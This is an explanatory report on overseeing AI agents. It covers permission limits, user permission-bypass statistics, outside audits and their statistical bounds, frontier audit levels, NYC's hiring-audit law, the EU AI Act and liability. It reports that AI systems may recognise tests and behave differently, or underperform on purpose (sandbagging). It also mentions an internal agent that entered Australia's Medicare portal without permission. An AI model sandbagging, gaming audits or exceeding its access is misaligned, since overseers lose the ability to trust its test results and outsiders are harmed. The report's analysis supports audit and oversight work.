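Accepting liability helps the company only if someone can pay. In the paper's example, an agent bids about $5 for a job and puts up a bond of 50 cents. The figures are only illustrative, but a bond that size would cover one 20,000th of a $10,000 overpayment. Signed reports are also limited, because they show who vouched for the work but not whether it was right. If firebreaks stop the work too often, users may approve the requests out of habit, a danger Tomašev and colleagues recognise. Restricting what each agent can access prevents losses instead of only assigning responsibility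 for them.

### What limits cost

To limit an agent's authority, someone has to work out what access it needs, set up its accounts and logins, and keep them up to date. The company also still has to pay for the work it doesn't let the agent do.

If the agent saves $10 per invoice, it saves the company $5,000 a day before any losses from errors. Suppose five invoices a day exceed the $10,000 cap, so a clerk pays them the old way and the company loses $50 of the saving. Suppose the clerk also confirms ten new suppliers or changed bank details a day, at $20 each, and spends $50 worth of time on the evening comparison. Together, these limits and checks cost the company $300 a day, or 6 per cent of the saving.

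Over 250 working days, that comes to $75,000 a year. In return, the largest possible loss falls from $10 million to $60,000, even without the hourly cap. The limits would pay for themselves if the company would otherwise lose $10 million more than about once in 130 years. A firm with five invoices a day would find the limits harder to justify, because it saves only $50 a day and the set-up takes nearly as much work.

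Limits also make the agent less useful when something unexpected happens. If a supplier changes banks on Friday evening, its payment waits until a clerk returns on Monday. An agent without internet access cannot look up why an address no longer works. Users then have a reason to loosen the limits. When they do, they see the benefit immediately but may never notice the added risk.

Many Claude Code users loosen the limits on what it can do without asking. According to Anthropic's data, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run shell commands without asking, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Most of these users had written broad rules. Of all active command-line users, 5 per cent had allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had the broad rules for languages such as Python that auto mode suspends.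 Only about 1.5 per cent had written only narrower rules, such as one allowing a single harmless command.

In addition, 62 per cent had at some point either skipped permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Twenty-five per cent of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Some of these may have run in isolated environments, where bypassing the checks is much safer, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

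People also choose broad permissions because they are the easiest to set up. Abdelwahab describes the token in the PocketOS incident as the result of "the path of least resistance". Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that protection must be easy enough for people to routinely use it correctly. A hosting company could follow that advice by giving new tokens narrow permissions unless the customer asks for broader ones.

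An organisation can also choose which limits its users may loosen. If an agent works on copies of the data in an isolated environment, letting it run any command there risks little, and users have less reason to remove the limits that protect the live data. Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending code or passwords to outside destinations, even when the user wants to go ahead, and organisations can add other prohibitions. Users who need to do these things have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which is harder to do by accident than clicking "allow".

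### Harm within the limits

Limits don't prevent an agent from doing harm within its permissions. If the invoice agent gets 2 per cent of payments wrong, it makes ten errors a day. At $1,000 each, uncaught errors would cost $200,000 over 20 working days, more than three times the $60,000 the company could lose in one disastrous day. Every one of those payments could be below the cap and go to an approved supplier, so the company still needs someone to check the payments.

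Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read suppliers' contracts and send them emails could reveal one supplier's prices to another. Removing either permission would prevent this, but the agent may need both to settle a disputed bill. The company could instead let the agent draft the emails and have a clerk send them.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access unless someone has specifically granted it, which protects against many dangers nobody has anticipated. But this only works if people know what they are granting. Crane thought he had created a token for managing web addresses, and the developer who lost 48,218 files thought the test folder contained only copies.

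The limits an organisation sets on its AI agent may also protect only the organisation itself. Services Australia never gave OpenAI's agent permission to enter the Medicare portal, and it had no control over the agent's internet access. To protect outsiders, the organisation that runs an agent has to restrict which outside systems the agent can contact, even when the organisation's own data is safe.

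One way to find gaps in the limits is to try to break them. The invoice company could use the agent's login to attempt a one-dollar payment to an unapproved account, and ask a clerk to restore last night's backup on a spare computer. Crane could have found out what his token allowed by trying to delete an empty test volume with it.

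## What can an outside audit establish?

If a company tests its agent's limits itself, its customers and suppliers have only the company's word for the results. An outside audit gives them an independent judgement. The value of that judgement depends on what the auditor examined, which may be an organisation's procedures, a system's behaviour or the system's effects on people.

### Procedures, behaviour and effects

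Suppose the invoice company hires an auditor to examine its **procedures**. The auditor reads the company's rules for the agent, interviews the clerk and inspects a sample of the records. The auditor might find that the clerk signed off the evening comparison on 248 of 250 working days. That doesn't show that the comparisons caught any errors, because a clerk who signed without looking would produce the same records.

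To audit the system's **behaviour**, the auditor runs it on cases with known answers. This requires access to the version the company uses, with the same instructions, tools and filters. For an agent, the auditor also needs a log of every step. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, explains in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that older tests checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake it made while doing so.

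An audit of **effects** examines what happened to people. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, is an example. At the invoice company, the auditor might ask whether small suppliers wait longer for their money. To find out, the auditor needs records of real decisions and their outcomes, along with facts about the suppliers that the company may not hold. To show that the AI system caused a difference in waiting times, the auditor also needs a comparison, such as similar invoices that the company handled without the system.

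| What the auditor examines | Access needed | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Rules, records of decisions, staff interviews | The organisation did or didn't follow its stated procedures |
| Behaviour | The system as deployed, test cases, logs of its steps | The system fails no more often than a stated rate in conditions like those tested |
| Effects | Real decisions, outcomes, facts about the people affected | Outcomes differ between groups or, with a suitable comparison, the system changed them |

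A good result in one row doesn't guarantee a good result in another. For example, even if the agent gets only one invoice in 1,000 wrong and the clerk follows every rule, all the errors could fall on the same small supplier.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Audits of behaviour can give the most exact conclusions, because the number of trials determines how low a failure rate they can demonstrate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that *n* independent trials produce no failures is

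(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Any higher failure rate would have produced a clean result less than one time in 20. When *p* is small, the formula is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/*n*. The invoice company's figure of 660 clean audits came from this rule. An auditor needs about 30,000 clean trials to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the auditor needs about 47,000 trials in total.

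As with the invoice system, a system that is good enough may still not pass. A system must fail no more than about once in 285,000 trials to have a 90 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure.

Even a system that passes an audit may carry more risk than it seems to. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, a failure rate of up to one in 10,000 still allows up to 100 failures a day.

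The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who recognises only 70 per cent of them needs about 43,000 trials with no detected failures, rather than 30,000, to establish the same bound. And the trials must be independent. If the auditor writes 300 test cases and rewords each one 100 times, the system may treat all the versions of a case alike. In the worst case, the 30,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 300, and the bound is one in 100.

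**Updates** end the guarantee, even when the model itself stays the same, because the auditor tested a different system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests between models can alter a system's behaviour. They warn that parts of an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. If checking a trial costs $3, repeating 30,000 trials costs $90,000, and doing so after every weekly update costs about $4.7 million a year. Old results may still be some evidence about a system after a minor change, but the 3/*n* formula can't show how much.

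Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or go back for review when those conditions change. Continuous monitoring between audits can detect some of these changes.

**Unrepresentative tests** can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the auditor tests 30,000 domestic invoices and finds no errors, but 1 per cent of the company's invoices are in foreign currencies and the system gets a tenth of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then at least one in 1,000, ten times the bound of one in 10,000. Red-teaming has the opposite bias, because testers choose the cases most likely to cause trouble. The failures they find are real, but their failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

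**Different behaviour under test** is harder to correct for. Suppose a system recognises 90 per cent of the test cases as tests and behaves perfectly on those. Only the other 3,000 trials are evidence about normal use, so the bound is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. The auditor usually doesn't know what share of the cases the system recognised, and if it recognised every case, the trials provide no bound.

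A system may also underperform in tests of dangerous abilities (*sandbagging*), or do well because its developer trained it on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to keep or train on an auditor's tests. The auditor can plant distinctive strings of text in the tests to check later whether a company broke that promise. The auditor can also look for sandbagging in the model's internal computations, and compare the tested model's statistical signature with the public model's. These precautions make the result more believable, but they don't restore an exact bound.

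### New York City's experience with hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is one of the few AI audit laws that have been in force for several years. It covers *automated employment decision tools*, software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, and must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the auditor must be independent and that violations carry civil penalties.

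The central measure is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30 and 24 per cent and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

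The ratio is also uncertain in small samples. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a measured ratio of 0.8 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.93. With 100 of each, the interval is about 0.5 to 1.27, so the tool might strongly favour men or somewhat favour women. Because the ratio depends only on the share of each group the tool selects, it doesn't show whether the tool rejected the better candidates.

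The law leaves much of the rest to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists several open questions: how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found problems with how reliable the data is and which groups an audit includes. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits.

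Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

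The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some had no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell these cases from a violation, which is why Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence that hiring tools in general are fair, because an employer with a worse result had a reason to conclude that the law didn't apply.

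The city's enforcement did little to close this gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed employers. The department had particular trouble with employers who disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

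RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the department had found one. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6 per cent of them. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. A register of hiring tools that required sellers to report each customer would address the underlying problem more directly, because the city would know which employers should have published an audit.

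### Auditing the companies that build frontier models

Auditing the developer of a *frontier* model, a general-purpose model close to the most capable available, is much harder than auditing a hiring tool, which has one main job and makes decisions an auditor can count. The developer runs many versions at once, some only for its own staff, and the worst outcomes may be too rare or dangerous to test directly.

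Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be. At the lowest level, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements, while at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
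| AAL-2 | Months; sample logs, safety documents, computing records, interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models, relevant staff and records | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
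| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

Even a correct audit can mislead if readers apply its findings too widely. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. For example, an auditor may find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled, but that finding doesn't cover an internal agent with far more access and weaker safeguards.

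The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI, so an AAL-1 audit of the company's public products would not have covered it. An AAL-2 auditor could have asked for records of past incidents, but OpenAI hadn't yet identified this one. To find it, an auditor would have needed to search the agent's logs, which is more likely at AAL-3.

At AAL-1, the conclusions are also weaker than a statistical bound. In one of the paper's examples, a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A more skilled tester might draw out an ability that the first one missed, and a bound of 3/*n* does not account for that possibility.

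The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and AAL-4 as infeasible, and estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. The paper acknowledges that its cost figures are loose guesses, and many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from more auditing. But it is useful even to readers who doubt the case for more audits, because it is unusually specific about what each level cannot detect.

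#### Laws and pledges

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report misconduct. California's SB 813, as introduced the same year, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits.

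Brundage and colleagues suggest annual or twice-yearly reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture, and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. A model's behaviour can change faster, so a yearly test of it could be out of date for most of the year.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company instead of visiting it once a year, could follow these changes as they happen. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. What they can establish will depend on their access. An evaluator who can choose which logs to read and can publish the findings could approach AAL-3, while one who sees only what the company provides might do no better than AAL-1. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access and dispense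 with their evaluations. Daily contact may also make evaluators reluctant to criticise colleagues, so the pledges need terms that protect evaluators who report bad news.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

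1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The third layer is mainly an audit of procedures. An auditor could test the controls by trying to get a harmful action past them, but the accord doesn't require that, or any measurement of failure rates or effects on people. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, still considers it a shift for an administration whose officials had distrusted many leading safety evaluators because of their ties to effective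 altruism. That movement seeks the most effective ways to help others, and its supporters generally favour slowing AI development.

On 3 December, after government officials met the companies, the White House announced dates for some of these steps, as CNA reported.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
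| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. That could be an advantage if they help make the standards testable. But an auditor who helps design a company's controls later judges their own work, a conflict of interest that independence rules in other industries are meant to prevent.

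### Who pays, who sets the criteria and who accredits?

Most outside auditors depend on the company they audit for money, information or both. A contract can guarantee payment whatever the result, but the auditor may still soften a report to win next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Evaluators who take no fee face similar pressure if they need the company's permission to test its next model.

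One remedy is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any one client. Other industries often treat 10 or 15 per cent as the point at which independence is in doubt. Staying below that level is difficult with so few frontier developers. A firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees and had no other work would get about 17 per cent of its income from each.

Insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry could pay for the audit instead. Insurers have a particular reason to want accurate reports, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues prefer such arrangements in principle, but they acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well they work and don't recommend a specific one. Under a levy, the company would still have considerable influence if it could choose its auditor.

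The choice of criteria matters as much as the payment, because an honest auditor can confirm that a company met a standard that was too low. The minimum standards due in January are internal, and no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for frontier audits. Brundage and colleagues note that companies' existing safety claims are often too vague to verify. They want auditors to choose their own measures and widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. Publishing the questions and pass marks before testing would also make it harder for the company or the auditor to adjust them afterwards.

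The accord also doesn't specify who is competent to audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent checks on the quality of audits. Reports should also state what the auditor left out. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules for auditors, partly because careless competitors can undercut those who do the work properly.

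Both critics have a commercial interest in such rules. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and A-LIGN could also benefit if accreditation kept out cheaper rivals. Their argument about undercutting is still sound. If customers can't tell a careful audit from a careless one, a developer has little reason to pay for the careful one. But accreditation should test whether auditors find problems, for instance by giving them systems with known faults, as well as check that they hold the right certificates.

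Desai points to a new service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests are better than annual ones, but an agent may change many times in three months.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* takes the opposite view of accreditation. It sees an advantage in letting developers choose auditors without a government licence, because licensing can be slow and hold back innovation. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could punish companies that break their public promises. That would work best against a company that hired no auditor. A company that hired a lenient one would have kept its promise to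 hire an external auditor, so the FTC might have nothing to enforce.

Brundage and colleagues propose a middle course modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. A private non-profit body would write the standards, subject to government approval, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. This "auditor of auditors" could adapt faster than a government agency, but it would need protection from both the industry and the government.

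A government can also do the testing itself, which removes the commercial conflict of interest but can create a political one. The US government has a testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

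The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its safety reports. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the estimated prices, that would pay for about ten AAL-2 audits if the centre did nothing else. Without published reports, outsiders can't check whether political pressure has changed its conclusions.

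## What does the law require of supervisors, and who answers when they fail?

An auditor may find that a company's supervisors miss most of its AI system's errors. Whether the company has broken the law, and who pays for the harm, depends on the country and on what the system does.

The most detailed rules on supervision are in the European Union's AI Act. They cover only *high-risk* systems, which include those used for hiring, education and credit scoring, as well as AI in some products that already have to meet safety rules. They don't cover reading invoices, but they would cover a European bank that uses AI to score people's loan applications, even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

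### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 applies to the *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The bank's loan officers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name
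- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, for example with a stop button

The provider builds some safeguards into the system and identifies others for the bank to carry out. For example, it might add a screen that lists the main reasons for each score and instruct the officers to compare the applicant's stated income with payslips.

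Article 26 applies to the *deployer*, in this case the bank. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must monitor the system, although a bank can meet this duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance. If the bank has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

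Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from security camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed uses, such as the bank's, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

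Neither article sets a minimum share of errors a supervisor must catch or specifies when a supervisor should override the system. In *Trustworthy AI*, Slosser, Aasa and Olsen criticised the 2021 draft for not specifying when to override, and the final text still doesn't. They point out that a person may wrongly override a machine as easily as wrongly trust it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) concluded that the draft did not require anyone to test whether oversight works.

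The duty on automation bias is especially easy to meet formally without reducing the bias. A provider could put a warning in the manual, and an officer could read it and still accept a wrong score. Planting wrong scores among the applications would show whether the warning works, but neither article expressly requires such a test.

### When does a human decision count?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers some of the same decisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their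 view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. If a bank officer clicks "confirm" on every refusal, the bank can argue that the officer made the decision. In guidance that Laux quotes, European data-protection authorities have tried to prevent this by requiring oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

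The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so Article 22 can apply to the credit agency even when a person at the bank signs the refusal.

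The court didn't define how much reliance on a score is too much, and the override rate alone can't settle the question. A more direct test would be to give officers identical applications with different scores. If they approve an application with a high score and refuse the same one with a low score, the score effectively determines the decision.

### Financial regulators in Britain and Singapore

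The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its existing rules to AI instead of writing separate ones. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, including 20 brief case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the publication covers AI that a firm buys, AI embedded in other software, and tools that only support staff decisions. Few firms could therefore argue that it doesn't cover their AI because a person makes the final decision.

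According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful, not a box-ticking exercise. It found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and that staff had no clear way to report problems or challenge a decision. Adding these arrangements later left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that one firm, by contrast, had set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment.

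Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it. These are usually different people. A loan officer might oversee individual decisions, while a senior manager answers for how many applications each officer has to review. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for the AI agents they use, even if another company supplied the system.

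The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the 105 firms that completed a full survey by the FCA and the Bank of England had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey covers only the firms that took part, but it suggests that many will have to decide how much more authority to give their agents. The Mills Review, a report for the FCA's board, sets out five levels of autonomy. According to Mondaq's *The Mills Review*, a person approves the key steps at level 4 and only observes at level 5. The FCA also intends its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses. These reports could reveal weak supervision before anyone is harmed.

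The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) also asks for controls in proportion to risk. In a consultation draft of November 2025, it proposed that financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how much the institution relies on it. MAS's separate framework for agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, gives more detailed guidance on authorising an agent's actions, recording them and referring them to a person, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB.

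| | Who answers | What supervision should achieve | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider for the design, the deployer for the use | People can understand, override and stop the system | Binding once it applies, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| FCA publication | The firm and its senior managers | Meaningful oversight, in proportion to the risk | Examples of how to follow existing binding rules |
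| MAS guidelines | The financial institution | Controls in proportion to its exposure and its use of AI | Not binding law, but MAS can consider compliance when it assesses an institution |

None of the three sets a minimum catch rate. Pan argues that a bank should be able to explain what risk each human checkpoint controls, and that the industry needs evidence on where human intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. MongoDB sells software to banks and may gain from fewer manual checks, but a bank that followed Pan's proposal could also find that it needs more of them.

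### Should evidence come before adoption?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that their basic approach is wrong for two reasons. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies require of them, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly. Second, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. If critics object that a benefits agency's algorithm is inaccurate, the agency can reply that a caseworker reviews every decision, even if the caseworker corrects very few of the errors.

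Green would require the agency, before adopting the system, to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all and to produce experimental evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification and reject it.

Laux agrees that the solution lies in institutional design, and sees much merit in Green's proposal. But he doubts that evidence can settle every question. Researchers can count deaths and injuries, but they can't measure whether supervisors make decisions fairer until people agree on what fairness means. He also notes that the evidence on human bias is still disputed and varies between tasks.

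Laux's alternative is *institutionalised distrust*, an idea he takes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Democracies hold elections and keep courts independent in case officials are dishonest or incompetent, and citizens can trust the government more as a result. He applies the same reasoning to people who supervise AI and proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies.

| Principle | What it means for supervision | Difficulty |
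|---|---|---|
| Justification | Show that supervisors are competent and test how they perform | Tests can give a false sense of certainty about values |
| Periodical mandates | Rotate outside auditors so that they don't depend on one client | New auditors know less about the system |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide together | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
| Limited competence of institutions | Divide power between bodies that can check one another | Power may move to a less capable body |
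| Justiciability and accountability | Provide complaints, appeals and possibly liability for supervisors | People need information before they can complain |
| Transparency | Disclose whether human involvement is real and how well it works | The public has to be able to understand the information |

How well the principle of collective decisions works depends on the voting rule. Suppose each supervisor catches 13.6 per cent of errors, the rate for Anthropic's testers, and does so independently of the others. If two supervisors must both approve, as in the AI Act's rule for biometric matches, they catch about 25 per cent. Laux suggests that two people are too few for a group to improve on its members' judgement, and that a third should join them. But if the three decide by majority vote, they catch only about 5 per cent, because two of them have to notice the same error. If any one of the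 three can block the decision, they catch about 35 per cent, though they also block more correct decisions. Two supervisors may also do worse than this calculation suggests if each relies on the other to do the checking.

To make his case, Green would need to show that oversight fails in the particular job where a government wants to use it. The share of errors people catch varies widely between experiments, and in one randomised trial, child-welfare workers with an algorithm's help reduced injuries to children. He would also need to show that a test before adoption predicts how supervisors perform a year later, when errors have become routine or rare. To measure a catch rate of about 70 per cent to within five percentage points, an agency needs roughly 320 errors. At an error rate of 2 per cent, that means about 16,000 ordinary cases, unless the agency plants errors. A long wait for evidence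 also harms people if the existing process makes more mistakes than the new one would.

Laux would need to show that his principles help supervisors catch more errors, since his paper lists the effects he expects but reports no test of them. A government could test this by introducing second reviewers or an appeals process in randomly chosen offices and comparing how many planted errors those offices and the others correct. If the chosen offices did no better, the principles would be open to Green's second criticism, that they make the system look more trustworthy without making it safer.

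### Blaming the nearest person

When supervision fails, people often blame the supervisor. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

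One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the controls signaled the valve to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators believed it was shut. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over in conditions where they rarely flew by hand. In both cases people made serious mistakes, but the system's design had made those mistakes more likely.

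Office software can put people in the same position without any emergency. Suppose the invoice company requires a clerk to approve each of its agent's 500 daily payments. If comparing an invoice with the delivery record takes four minutes, the clerk can check 120 in an eight-hour day and must either approve the other 380 unread or pay them late. When a wrong payment goes out, the log shows that the clerk approved it, but not that the clerk had no time to check it.

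The clerk's defenders can cite the AI Act's requirement that supervisors have competence, training, authority and support, at least where a system is high-risk. The FCA's focus on senior managers also helps, because they can hire more staff or slow the agent down. But a manager far removed from the work may still blame subordinates. The company could prevent this by recording each supervisor's workload, the information they saw and whether they had the power to refuse. An investigator could then tell a supervisor who ignored a clear warning from one who never had a realistic chance of catching the error.

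### Should the user or the developer pay?

A company may have to pay for harm even if no individual did anything wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the producer was at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries and property damage, but not a wrongly refused loan. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have introduced a presumption of fault for AI operators.

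Who pays for harm also affects who checks the AI's output. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares the incentives in an economic model. A user must choose between a safe option and a risky one that could harm other people, and can buy advice from an AI system. The advice is correct unless the system is *hallucinating* (producing plausible but false output), in which case it is no better than a coin toss. The user can pay to check the output, which exposes some hallucinations. The developer can invest in making the system more reliable, but the user cannot see how much it invests.

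This example uses the values from one of the paper's graphs, with each unit taken to be $1,000. An engineering firm gains $4,000 from a risky design. Thirty per cent of such designs are dangerous, and a dangerous one causes $20,000 of harm to other people and $4,000 of damage to the firm's reputation. Checking costs $200 and exposes 80 per cent of hallucinations. If the system is reliable 60 per cent of the time and recommends going ahead with a design, there is a 9.7 per cent chance that the design is dangerous.

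| Who pays for the harm | Firm's expected gain if it goes ahead unchecked | Firm's expected gain if it checks first | Better choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $1,680 | $2,300 | Check |
| The developer | $3,610 | $2,690 | Go ahead |

The firm checks if it has to pay for the harm, but not if the developer does. If the firm's reputational loss were larger, it might check even if the developer were liable. Or it might avoid the AI system, because it knows it would be tempted to skip the check. Developer liability can therefore lead to too little risk-taking as well as too much.

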